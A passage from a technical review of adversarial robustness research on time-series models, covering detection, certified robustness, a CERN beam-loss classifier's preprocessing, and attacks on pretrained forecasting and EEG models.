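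Smaller perturbations were much harder to detect. When the perturbation budget fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the wavelet method's average detection rate for FGSM dropped from 92.7% to 44.0%. An attacker who knew about the detector could also remove the frequencies it relies on, as the smooth attacks on ECGs and the UCR archive already do for other purposes. Kocal and colleagues didn't test such an attack. This omission could matter a lot, because Ding and colleagues' attack had already evaded most of an autoencoder detector's checks by changing only a few time steps.

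Choosing a better network reduced the number of successful attacks but did not stop them all. On fully attacked data, the attack success rate was 16.3 percentage points lower than with a randomly chosen network and only 1.9 points higher than with the best available choice. On the gesture dataset, 42.9% of attacks still succeeded. The system can do no better than the most resistant of the 14 networks in its library, none of which has a defence of its own.

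### Explanations as a check

A person can also look for an attack by checking an explanation, which is a map of the time steps that mattered most for the label. If a classifier reports an abnormal heartbeat and the map highlights an empty stretch between beats, something is probably wrong. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, published in February 2026, shows that an attacker can change the label while keeping the map plausible.

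The attack, called TSEF, jointly minimises the loss for the attacker's chosen label and the distance between the new map and a reference map. An ordinary L∞ attack does this poorly because it changes almost every time step, and the many small contributions spread the highlighting over the whole series. TSEF instead selects a few connected stretches and strengthens or weakens individual frequencies inside them.

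The table shows results for a transformer classifier and the explanation method TimeX++. Agreement measures how well the map ranks the reference time steps above the others, and 1 is perfect.

| Data | PGD, success | PGD, agreement | TSEF, success | TSEF, agreement | Random changes, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84.6% | 0.258 | 84.8% | 0.845 | 0.786 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 74.5% | 0.484 | 78.9% | 0.661 | 0.452 |
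| ECG | 94.6% | 0.639 | 95.1% | 0.713 | 0.636 |

On LowVar, checking the explanation would have revealed PGD but not TSEF. On the ECGs, the explanation map stayed about as close to the reference under PGD as under random changes, so the check would have given little warning of even an ordinary attack.

TSEF needs the parameters of both the classifier and the explanation method. Its perturbation budget is a tenth of each series' full range, which for a z-normalised heartbeat is usually several times the common budget of 0.1. No one tested whether a doctor would accept the altered traces and their explanation maps. Still, the result shows that a sensible explanation doesn't prove the input is untampered.

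### Guarantees instead of tests

Certified robustness replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists within a certain distance. The usual method is randomised smoothing. Consider a detector that gives each stretch of a series an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The smoothed version adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and uses the median score. Altering the input by a small δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, but the old and new clouds still overlap, which limits how many copies can cross the threshold. The median therefore stays on the same side for every δ with an L2 norm of at most

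r = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, q is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies on the median's side, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and q is 97.7%, r is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The guarantee also covers adapted attacks, because the proof makes no assumption about how the attacker finds δ. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, so the answer may still be wrong.

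Two frameworks express certified robustness guarantees in terms that suit time series better than the L2 norm. Belkhouja and Doppa's 2022 framework, whose attack preserved summary statistics, also gives certified bounds in terms of those statistics. Such a bound can't usefully cover every series with similar statistics, because shuffling the values in a heartbeat recording can leave its statistics unchanged while destroying the heartbeat's shape.

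Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, convert r into a guarantee for dynamic time warping, though for anomaly detectors, not classifiers. For each value in the input, they take the largest gap between it and any value up to four steps away. M is the largest of these gaps, and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. The guaranteed warping distance is

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and 0 otherwise

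The subtraction is necessary because warping can replace a value with a nearby one without adding to the measured distance. For a single-channel input of 50 values, with r = 0.5 and every gap equal to 0.05, R is about 0.35 and e is about 0.31. If every gap is 0.1, R is about 0.71 and there is no guarantee, so smooth signals are much easier to certify than steep ones.

The researchers tested three detectors on eight datasets. The average guaranteed distance ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, with a median of about 0.06 over the 24 combinations. For comparison, changing all 50 values of a single-channel input by the usual 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.71. Warping can make the corresponding distance smaller, but most of these guarantees are still much smaller than the attacks researchers normally run. The share of inputs with any guarantee ranged from 10.6% to 99.9%.

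The highest certified share belongs to a credit card fraud detector whose F1 score fell from 0.192 to 0.003 after smoothing. A detector that gives nearly every input the same answer is easy to certify but useless. The largest certified distances also need checking, because three of the reported maxima are above 2.2, and the method can't guarantee more than about 1.2 with 1,000 noisy copies, 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5.

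The researchers also attacked one detector with a warping distance of up to 1.0, well beyond the average guaranteed distance. On one UCR dataset, its F1 score was 0.084 without a defence, 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with their version. The new certificate can't have caused the improvement over ordinary smoothing, because it only calculates a distance after the detector has given its answer. The gain must come from other differences, such as using the median or removing some of the noise before scoring. Each answer takes 1,000 passes through the detector. The researchers leave extending the method to classification for future work.

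## A beam-loss classifier at CERN and the effect of preprocessing

Archive files contain tidy series, but a classifier in regular use usually relies on other software to cut the incoming signal into windows, rescale each window and pad it to a fixed length. In April 2026, a study of a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, measured how much these steps change the outcome of an attack. The study, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, is by Xaver Fink and six colleagues from RWTH Aachen and CERN (RWTH Aachen, *Paper at NFM 2026*).

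### Finding the angle of a crystal

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends beams of protons or lead ions around a ring. Some particles stray from the core of the beam, and blocks called collimators absorb them before they can heat the superconducting magnets. With lead ions, CERN also uses bent crystals. A particle that enters a crystal almost parallel to its atomic planes follows their curve, which steers it into a second collimator. At the LHC's top energy, this process, called channeling, works efficiently only for particles angled within about 2.5 microradians of the planes, according to *Prospects to Apply Machine Learning to Optimize the Operation* by D'Andrea, Azzopardi and colleagues.

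Operators find the right angle by rotating the crystal slowly while monitors record the particles lost nearby. Far from the right angle, the crystal scatters particles like an ordinary collimator, and the losses beside it stay on a high plateau. Close to the right angle, those losses dip into a "channeling well", while losses at the second collimator rise because it catches the steered particles. Next to the well is a second plateau, lower than the first, where particles bounce off the atomic planes. The whole pattern spans a few tens of microradians of the crystal's 20,000-microradian range.

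The classifier reads two channels, the losses at the crystal and the losses at the second collimator, with one measurement per second. It chooses among three labels:

- "Channeling well" means that the full pattern is present.
- "Partial well" means that the dip is present without the lower plateau beside it. This happens when the particles follow a different set of planes, which steer them less efficiently.
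- "No channeling" means that there is no recognisable pattern.

Ricci (2025), in *Characterization, Control and Alignment of Crystal Collimators*, describes the network, which has two convolutional layers, with 256 and 160 filters, and averages their output over time before the last layer. This design closely resembles FCN, and CERN's page about an earlier version, *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, traces it to the review *Deep learning for time series classification*. The developers had 1,689 labelled pairs of signals from scans made between 2015 and 2022, and randomly set aside 296 pairs for testing. Some pairs came from different monitors during the same scan, so the test signals may resemble the training signals more than signals from a new scan would.

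During a scan, the network sees only a window of recent measurements. Its length in seconds is

W = 4 · (bending angle of the crystal) / (speed of rotation)

For a crystal bent by 50 microradians and turning at 1 microradian per second, the window covers 200 seconds, or 200 measurements per channel. It moves forward as new measurements arrive. The software z-normalises each channel within each window, then pads the start with zeros to reach the network's input length. That length is 630 in the version Fink and colleagues attacked, so a 200-second window would start with 430 zeros.

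After the scan, the software proposes an angle and an operator confirms it. Operators first used the system with lead ions in 2022. Ricci notes that mistaking a channeling well for a partial well may mean repeating part of the scan at a lower speed, and that running the LHC costs more than 100,000 Swiss francs an hour. D'Andrea and colleagues consider it worse when the system reports channeling that isn't there.

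### Series that no signal could produce

Attack software usually changes the numbers that go into a trained network. For this classifier, those numbers are the normalised and padded window. A window of only three measurements shows the problem.

| | First | Second | Third | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw window | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.63 |
| Normalised | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | 1 |
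| Third value raised by 0.1 | −1.22 | 0 | 1.32 | 0.03 | 1.04 |
| Normalised again | −1.21 | −0.03 | 1.24 | 0 | 1 |

The third row is within a budget of 0.1, but no raw signal could produce it, because normalisation always gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Fink and colleagues prove that, for any window that isn't constant, even the smallest budget allows some series that the preprocessing can never output. Padding creates another kind of impossible input, since an attack can change the zeros at the start, which never hold measurements.

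Normalising the altered series again makes it a possible input, as in the last row, but also changes the attack. The third value is now only 0.02 above its original level, and the second has changed even though the attacker didn't alter it. The network may then assign the original label again.

The proof doesn't show how often that happens. In a window of 200 measurements, raising one value by 0.1 moves the mean by only 0.0005, and a second normalisation would barely alter the series. But normalisation completely removes a uniform shift. Its effect on a real attack lies somewhere between these extremes and has to be measured.

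*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) had already distinguished, for images, between an attacker who can alter the preprocessed image and one who can alter only the input to preprocessing, for example through a compromised camera. It considers the second more realistic. In its tests, filters placed in front of the network undid part of the damage from several attacks, though it notes that attackers can recover some of the effect by including the filters when they compute the attack.

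### Moving the attack to the raw signal

Fink and colleagues did this for normalisation and padding. They put an extra layer in front of the network that builds an altered raw window and then preprocesses it as the real system would:

x̂ = x₀ + σ(x₀) · ( 0.10 · u_shared + 0.02 · u_channel )

Here x₀ is the raw window and σ(x₀) is the standard deviation of each channel. At every time step, the attacker chooses one u_shared for both channels and a separate u_channel for each, all between −1 and 1. The layer normalises x̂ using the new mean and standard deviation of x̂, resets the padding to zero and passes the result to the network.

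Suppose that at one time step u_shared is 1, and u_channel is −0.5 for the crystal and 1 for the second collimator. The crystal's reading then rises by 0.09 standard deviations and the collimator's by 0.12. If the standard deviations are 10 and 200 in raw units, the readings rise by 0.9 and 24 units. A single raw limit for both channels would be far too loose for the crystal or far too tight for the collimator.

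The attack software now searches over u and needs no other change. Because the gradient passes through the normalisation, the search avoids changes that normalisation would remove. Xintian Han and colleagues had used the same idea for ECGs when they put smoothing inside their attack instead of applying it afterwards.

The formula also limits the noise to changes of at most 0.12 standard deviations per reading, and the changes in the two channels can never differ by more than 0.04. During channeling, losses fall at the crystal and rise at the second collimator. Noise that mostly affects both monitors together cannot imitate or hide this pattern, whereas an attack that could move the channels independently could do so by pushing them in opposite directions.

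The researchers chose the two limits after analysing the background noise in ordinary recordings, and describe them as a conservative upper bound on plausible sensor fluctuations. However, the limits scale with the standard deviation of each window, and real noise doesn't grow when a channeling well enters the window. In a flat window containing only noise, the limits allow changes of only 12% of the noise's own standard deviation. The test may therefore be too lenient for flat windows and too harsh for windows with a deep well.

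*MiniFool* (2025), an attack for physics data, weighs progress towards a chosen output against a χ² statistic instead of setting a fixed limit on perturbations. The statistic measures how improbable a perturbation is given the experimental uncertainties. If errors are independent, a change of twice the uncertainty adds four times as much to χ² as a change equal to the uncertainty. The CERN model treats every change within its limits as equally acceptable, so it can't rank the perturbations it finds by how likely they are to occur.

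### Results on 296 windows

The network correctly labelled 278 of the 296 test windows (93.9%). Fink and colleagues attacked it with PGD, using the software libraries Foolbox and ART. They recorded the robust accuracy each library reported, then rebuilt each altered window as a raw signal and ran it through the complete system.

| What the attack could change | Preprocessing included in the attack | Library | Reported robust accuracy | After the check |
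|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and per-channel noise | Normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Shared and per-channel noise | Normalisation and padding | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Shared and per-channel noise | Padding only | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Shared and per-channel noise | Normalisation only | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| Any value, by up to 0.12 | Normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
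| Any value, by up to 0.12 | Neither | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The last row shows the default attack, which is run directly on the network's input. It appeared to succeed on 268 of the 296 windows, but only 69 of those successes survived the check. Therefore, no signal in the real system could cause about three quarters of the classifier's apparent failures.

Leaving out preprocessing can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the fourth row, the attack could change the padding, and the check then erased those changes. Accuracy after the check was 91.9%, close to the 93.9% without an attack, but it fell to 83.8% when an attack from the same library took the padding into account. Checking existing perturbations removes false successes but doesn't find the valid perturbations that the attack missed.

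The noise model also affected accuracy. With preprocessing fully included, accuracy was 66.9% when each value could move independently by 0.12, and 79.4% when most of the noise had to be shared. Results from the two libraries differed by 4.4 percentage points, although both ran PGD with the same settings. For the shared noise model, Foolbox's lower figure of 79.4% is the better estimate of robust accuracy.

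Two of the checked figures, 66.9% and 76.7%, are below that estimate. The paper says the check accepted a perturbation only if it fit the shared noise model. If the researchers applied that rule to every row, the perturbations behind the 66.9% were valid, and robust accuracy under the shared model is at most 66.9%. But an attack that controls both channels independently would rarely change them by amounts within 0.04 of each other, so the check in the last two rows probably tested only whether the label still changed. In that case, the 76.7% and the 79.4% refer to different sets of allowed perturbations, and their closeness doesn't mean that the two attacks had consistent results.

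The paper also defines robust accuracy slightly differently than usual. Its formula counts the windows whose label the attack failed to change, whether or not that label was correct. If the formula is taken literally, the 235 windows behind the 79.4% figure could include up to 18 that the network had already misclassified, and the share both correct and unchanged could be as low as 73.3%.

Fink and colleagues tested robustness with attacks, so none of these figures is a guarantee. They wanted to prove robustness formally, but most verification tools can't handle normalisation without special extensions, because it involves squares, a square root and division by a number that depends on the input.

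### What follows for results on the archive

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed their perturbations on archive series that were already normalised, and fed the altered series straight to the network. If a deployed system normalised its input again, some of those perturbations would lose their effect. The 27.3% accuracy that their ResNet kept under BIM may therefore underestimate such a system's accuracy. The figure still applies if an attacker can write directly to the network's input.

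The 67-point gap at CERN, between 9.5% and 76.7%, can't be used as a correction, though. It comes from one network and one set of signals, and the study didn't isolate the effect of normalisation. In the tests with ART, ignoring the padding produced a gap of about 20 points, and ignoring the change in normalisation produced one of about 9. Most series in the archive are the same length as the others in their dataset and need no padding, so the padding problem hardly applies to them.

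How much of a perturbation normalisation removes also depends on how evenly the perturbation is split between increases and decreases. Suppose an FGSM attack raises 60% of the values by 0.1 and lowers the other 40% by 0.1. The mean rises by 0.02, and subtracting it leaves changes of 0.08 and −0.12. Normalisation also changes the scale slightly, but most of the perturbation remains. It would remove much more of a perturbation that moved nearly all the values in the same direction.

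Anyone could test this on the archive, because Ismail Fawaz and colleagues published their altered series for every dataset. Normalising those series again and rerunning the network would show how many of the attacks still succeed. A fair estimate of robust accuracy would also need a new attack that includes the normalisation step.

### Training against worst-case noise

This test is useful even if nobody is trying to sabotage the crystals. Fluctuations in the monitors might happen to combine in a way that hides a channeling well, and the attack searches for the worst such combination. An attacker's access and motive are therefore irrelevant, but it matters more whether the noise model is realistic, because there is no reason to expect sensor noise to follow the network's gradient.

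Fink and colleagues used a shorter form of adversarial training, in which they continued training the finished classifier on windows altered by PGD. They then tested it at three noise levels.

| Shared and per-channel limits | Original network | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9% | 94.3% | 0.4 points |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 4.7 points |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% | 6.8 points |
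| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% | 18.6 points |

The gain was largest where the original network was weakest. Accuracy without an attack rose by 0.4 points, but that is a single window out of 296, too little to support the researchers' suggestion that the altered windows helped as extra training data. They also say that fine-tuning worked better than adversarial training from scratch, but give no figures.

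Doubling the middle noise level cut the original network's accuracy from 79.4% to 39.2%. Whether the system is judged safe enough therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers estimated the noise. The experiments also lack a comparison with random noise from the same model. The results show that several hundred small fluctuations can all push towards the wrong label, but they don't give the error rate to expect during a scan. Such a combination may be so unlikely that no operator will ever see it. The researchers conclude that fully autonomous alignment remains difficult, and an operator still confirms the angle.

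### Errors that last across windows

One wrong label during a scan may do little harm, because the next window arrives a second later and overlaps almost completely with the last. An operator can ignore a one-second drop in the probability of channeling. A wrong label that persists while the well passes through the window is more serious, since the operator might miss the right angle.

Persistent errors are also harder to cause. The window covers 200 measurements and advances one at a time, so each reading appears in 200 successive windows. Noise added once to that reading, at the sensor, must have the desired effect in all of them. Preprocessing makes this harder still because it normalizes each window using that window's own mean and standard deviation, so the same raw change has a slightly different size in each.

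Fink and colleagues call a misclassified window extendable if some allowed change to the next measurement, with all earlier readings left as they are, makes the next window misclassified too. To prove that an error must end after one window, one has to show that no allowed change to the new measurement can prolong it. This is an ordinary robustness proof in which the attacker chooses far fewer numbers.

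To show that lasting errors are possible, they took one recording that contained all three classes and, under the same limits as in the main test, computed a single perturbation to mislead the network on windows 190 to 205 together. The perturbation lowered the probability of "channeling well" throughout those windows and changed the label to "partial well", the mistake that may force a repeat scan.

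The researchers chose this single recording, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. They had expected an error in one window to often spread to its neighbours without further attack, because the network applies the same filters at every position. The demonstration doesn't test this, since the attack targeted all sixteen windows from the start. A direct test would attack single windows in many recordings and count how long each error lasts.

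A guarantee for a stream of overlapping windows is possible in principle. Kumar, Sadasiyan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, add random Gaussian noise to each incoming item before the network sees it. They prove a limit on how far an attacker can lower the average accuracy over the whole stream:

drop in average accuracy ≤ w · erf( ε / (2√2 · σ) )

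w is the number of items in a window, ε is the average size of the attacker's change to an item, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and erf is the Gauss error function. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the stream. It holds even if the attacker can alter the same item differently in every window, which allows for more kinds of change than sensor noise could cause. The method needs only one noisy copy of the input, while ordinary randomised smoothing may need up to a million. Kumar and colleagues tested it on human activity recognition and spoken keywords, and found that smaller windows gave stronger guarantees.

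The dependence on w is a serious obstacle for the CERN classifier. With σ = 1 (noise as large as the normalised signal) and ε = 0.1, the limit is a drop of 8 percentage points for a window of 2 items and 40 points for a window of 10. For 200 items the limit is 800 points, which guarantees nothing because a drop can't exceed 100. The limit falls below 100 points only if the average change stays below about 0.0125, roughly a tenth of what the CERN noise model allows in a single channel. A shorter window would strengthen the guarantee, but the window has to include both the well and the plateau beside it for the network to tell a channeling well from a partial one.

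## Larger pretrained models

The networks in the early benchmarks were small, and each learned only from one dataset's training series. A foundation model first learns from a large and varied collection of signals, often by filling in hidden stretches of them. Its developers or others then adapt it to a particular task. Such a model need not be large. BIOT, which is pretrained on EEG and other body signals, has only about one and a half times as many parameters as InceptionTime.

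| Model | Purpose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FCN, ResNet | Classification, trained from scratch | 0.26 and 0.5 million |
| BIOT | EEG | 3.2 million |
| CBraMod | EEG | 4.9 million |
| LaBraM-Base | EEG | 5.8 million |
| REVE-Base | EEG | 69.4 million |
| Mantis | General classification | about 8 million |
| MOMENT | General, including classification | up to about 385 million |
| Moirai | Forecasting | 13.8 to 311 million |
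| TimesFM | Forecasting | 200 and 500 million |
| Chronos | Forecasting | 8 to 710 million |

The EEG figures are from *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026), and the forecasting figures are from *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). EEG models vary more in size than the table suggests. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 55 of them, ranging from under a million to seven billion parameters, and found that larger ones did not necessarily perform better on new tasks.

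### Six forecasting models under attack

Most of the largest time-series models predict the next values of a series instead of labelling it. Zhang and colleagues tested six of these forecasting models with public weights. They gave each model the last 128 values of a series and altered those values to make the forecast worse. They used eight datasets, including solar power, weather, road traffic, sales and births.

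Their budget limits both the number of changes and the size of each one:

‖δ‖₀ ≤ r · L  and  ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attacker may change a share r of the L input values, so with L = 128 and r = 0.25, it may change 32. By default these were the last 32, because the forecast was most sensitive to the values just before it. The main results average over r and ε, each set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The scale of ε is a problem because the paper multiplies it by the variance of the input instead of the standard deviation. If the series has a variance of 1, this makes no difference, and the budgets are 2.5 to 10 times the usual 0.1. In raw units, a series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so ε = 0.5 allows changes of 50, or five standard deviations. For a series with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same ε allows changes of only a twentieth of a standard deviation.

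The researchers measured damage by the relative error deviation:

(error after the attack − error before) / error before

The error is the sum of the absolute forecasting errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. If an attack raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, the relative deviation is 1.5. A relative deviation of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means the error doubled.

PGD used the models' gradients, while the black-box attack SimBA used only their forecasts. SimBA adds a small pattern to the input, keeps it if the forecast gets worse, and otherwise tries subtracting the pattern. The table shows the relative deviation averaged over the eight datasets.

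| Model | Parameters | PGD, mean | PGD, range | SimBA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 200 million | 33.1 | 14.6 to 48.8 | 2.24 |
| Moirai | 91 million | 0.92 | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.40 |
| UniTS | not listed | 0.47 | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.07 |
| TimeMoE | 50 million | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Chronos | 46 million | not run | – | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | 11 million | not run | – | 1.35 |

TimesFM did far worse than the other models under PGD. Its largest deviation, 48.8 on the solar data, means that the error rose to almost 50 times the clean level. The clean error there was 0.36, so the attacked forecasts were off by roughly 18 times the average size of the actual values. On the weather data, the error rose to 39 times the clean level but reached only about 2, because the clean error was 0.05. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this relative measure can overstate the damage when the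 clean error is very low.

The PGD results, in which TimeMoE looks the most robust of the four models, are misleading. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD on all eight datasets, even though only PGD had access to the gradients. This is a warning sign of gradient masking. An attacker who has the gradients can also run SimBA, so TimeMoE's mean deviation under the better of the two attacks is at least 0.77, which is worse than UniTS's 0.47.

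The likely cause is TimeMoE's mixture-of-experts design, in which a gate sends each piece of the input to a few of many subnetworks. A small change can send a piece to a different subnetwork, and the gradient doesn't reflect what happens after the switch. Zhang and colleagues also suspect the gate, yet they list this kind of sparse structure among the designs that may improve robustness, a claim their SimBA results don't support.

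Chronos and TabPFN-TS were not tested with PGD because both models sort input values into bins, which blocks the gradient. Until someone adapts an attack to the binning, their results measure only their robustness to SimBA.

The researchers also tried to steer forecasts towards chosen targets, such as a flipped trend or an added steady drift. Here a score of 1 means the forecast matched the target exactly, and 0 means it came no closer. PGD scored between 0.58 and 0.80 on TimesFM when the target changed the whole forecast. When the target changed only a quarter of the forecast, the score was below 0.3 for TimesFM and about −6 for UniTS. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results on these local targets to how the models smooth their forecasts.

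However, a negative score is evidence that the attack failed, because leaving the input unchanged would have scored 0. SimBA also scored about −5 on UniTS, even though it keeps only steps that bring the forecast closer to the target. The published score therefore probably measures something other than what the attack was optimising.

### Longer inputs and larger models

Longer inputs made the clean forecasts more accurate but the attacks more damaging. Extending the input from 128 to 512 values raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold when the attacker could change half of the values. Unlike the comparison between UCR datasets, this test kept the data source the same, but it also let the attacker change 256 values instead of 64. Testing whether the longer input itself makes the model more fragile would require keeping that number fixed.

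Larger versions of the same model were usually more vulnerable to PGD. The exception was TimesFM, whose 200-million-parameter version was more vulnerable than the 500-million one. Size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to SimBA.

The finding for PGD rests on at most nine models, because only four of the six families allowed gradient attacks, and the paper lists three sizes of Moirai and two of each of the other three. The relative measure may also contribute to the finding, since a larger model that forecasts better can score worse even if the attack adds the same absolute error. For example, if an attack adds 0.1 to the error of two models, the deviation is 2 for the one with a clean error of 0.05 and 1 for the one with a clean error of 0.10.

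Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models give the attacker more directions in the input space to exploit. This is true of longer inputs, since each added value is another number to change, but a larger model that reads the same 128 values gives the attacker only those 128 to change. Extra parameters can make it more vulnerable only if its output is more sensitive to changes in those values, which depends on training as well as size.

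### Why forecasts don't settle the question for labels

An attack that slightly shifts the output on every series could raise a forecaster's error without changing any of a classifier's labels. A forecast is continuous, so even a small shift adds to the error, whereas a label changes only when the input crosses the border between two classes.

Forecasting error also has no upper limit. Suppose 100 series have equal errors and an attack multiplies one of those errors by 1,000. The average error becomes about 11 times as large. If an attack made a classifier get one more series wrong out of 100, its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

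The forecasters TimesFM, TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai have a further weakness. They normalise the input, forecast on the normalised scale, and then reverse the normalisation using the input's mean and spread. An attacker who shifts the mean or widens the spread can therefore move or stretch the forecast directly. A classifier lacks this weakness because normalisation removes such changes.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that transfer attacks using five standard methods raised the mean squared error of four small forecasters by 4.6% to 6.4% on average on ETT, a dataset from electricity transformers. In a separate study, PGD with access to TimesFM's gradients raised that model's absolute error on one ETT series by a factor of about 33. The gap can't be attributed to model size, because the two studies also differed in the attacker's access,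 the budgets and the error measures.

### Attacking an EEG classifier through its public encoder

The most direct evidence on pretrained classifiers comes from EEG. As with speech, many developers take an encoder with public weights and train a private classifier on top of it. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, studied an attacker who has the public encoder and a few labelled recordings but can't see or query the private classifier.

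This attacker has no classification loss to increase, so the method builds a substitute:

1. Run 20 labelled recordings per class through the encoder and average the features of each class. The averages serve as prototypes.
2. Rescale the features so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot don't dominate the comparison. Twenty recordings give poor estimates of this variation, so the method pulls each estimate part of the way towards the average.
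3. Compare a new recording with each prototype, and use FGSM to make it look less like its own class.

The loss in the last step is

−log( exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c) )

where s_c is the cosine similarity between the recording's features and the prototype of class c, and y is the correct class. The attack moves each value of the z-normalised recording by 0.1.

The researchers tested two kinds of private classifier. In one, the developer freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its features. In the other, the developer fine-tunes the encoder too. The table gives balanced accuracy on people the classifier wasn't trained on. Random guessing would give 25% on motor imagery and 50% on seizures.

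| Task and encoder | Frozen, before | Frozen, attacked | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery, LaBraM | 48.0% | 23.6% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Motor imagery, Neuro-GPT | 41.2% | 15.6% | 54.9% | 38.6% |
| Motor imagery, CBraMod | 45.4% | 13.5% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| Motor imagery, MIRepNet | 49.7% | 5.6% | 58.3% | 9.7% |
| Seizures, LaBraM | 55.6% | 31.2% | 59.0% | 48.7% |
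| Seizures, Neuro-GPT | 65.4% | 7.2% | 68.5% | 62.9% |
| Seizures, CBraMod | 54.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% | 53.2% |

Across all 36 combinations that used the three general encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy from 60.4% to 37.5%. These combinations also include emotion recognition and tests on people seen in training. The attack changed 43.7% of the predictions that had been correct, while Gaussian noise changed 7.6%. An older attack, which pushes the features away from their original position without using any labels, lowered balanced accuracy by only 5.9 points. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from using the few labelled recordings.

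The average loss was 31.8 points for frozen encoders and 14.0 for fine-tuned ones, probably because fine-tuning moves the private model's features away from the public ones. Similarly, in the results for pretrained audio encoders, systems that used a public encoder unchanged were the easiest to attack. Developers have another reason to fine-tune, since Liu and colleagues found that a linear classifier on frozen features is often not accurate enough.

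MIRepNet is the exception, gaining almost no protection from fine-tuning. Its developers pretrained it only on motor imagery, and Cong and colleagues suggest this keeps its features closer to the task.

The attacker doesn't need recordings from the target's own dataset. With 74 recordings per class from one person in another motor imagery dataset, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by 16.7 points on average across the three general encoders. With 20 recordings per class from the target's dataset, the average drop was 20.1 points, and with 100 it was 30.3.

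A smaller budget of 0.05 still lowered the average over the 36 combinations to 44.8%, and a budget of 0.20 lowered it to 32.2%. At the usual budget of 0.1, PGD lowered the average to 34.4%, only slightly lower than FGSM did, as extra steps tend to help less when a perturbation has to transfer.

These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because the researchers didn't use the private classifiers' own gradients to attack them. They also altered recordings after normalisation, which can overstate the damage, as the CERN tests showed. Most importantly, they didn't run the same tests on a small network trained from scratch. The study shows that an outsider can use public weights to attack a private classifier, but not that a pretrained classifier is weaker than EEGNet against an attacker who has the parameters of both.

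### ECG models and general time-series classifiers

Electrocardiogram (ECG) models may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *FOUND-AF* (2026) tested nine ECG foundation models with public weights as frozen encoders for detecting atrial fibrillation, the setup that was most vulnerable in the EEG study. However, no published study appears to have computed adversarial perturbations against an ECG foundation model. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) covers a different threat, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a person's recordings were in the training data.

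There also appears to be no published attack on Mantis or MOMENT. *EEG-FM-Bench* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both alongside seven EEG models, but measured only their performance without an attack. The UCR archive would suit such an attack well because results for ResNet and InceptionTime are already available for comparison.

### Language models that read a series

A language model can classify a time series included in its prompt. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) describes two ways to present the data. One is to write each value to a fixed precision, drop the decimal point and separate the digits, so that the model reads each digit as its own token. The other is to draw the series as a line plot or spectrogram for a model that accepts images.

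When a model reads a time series as digits, a smaller change in value can alter more digits. With two decimals, 0.51 becomes 0 5 1 and 0.59 becomes 0 5 9, so a change of 0.08 alters one digit. But 0.99 becomes 0 9 9 and 1.01 becomes 1 0 1, so a change of 0.02 alters all three. An attacker could look for values where a small change alters several digits. In a line plot, a small change in value moves the line only slightly. If the plot is 300 pixels high and covers six standard deviations, a change of 0.1 standard deviations moves the line by five pixels.

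No one appears to have published an adversarial attack on a language model that classifies raw time series. The closest work is *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), in which language models classify network connections from summary figures such as the number of bytes sent. They were easier to attack than LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees, on two datasets and harder on a third. The paper suggests two explanations for the vulnerability, which it presents as untested. A small numerical change can alter several tokens at once, and attention then spreads the effect to every other feature. A direct test would attack the same transformer with its input given once as numbers and once as text.

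*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports attacks on TimeGPT, a pretrained forecaster, and on LLMTime, a method that prompts a language model with digits. The language models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMa and Mistral, all now several generations old. The attacks degraded the forecasts far more than Gaussian noise of similar intensity did. The objections to applying forecasting results to classification hold here too.

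### Whether pretraining makes features smoother

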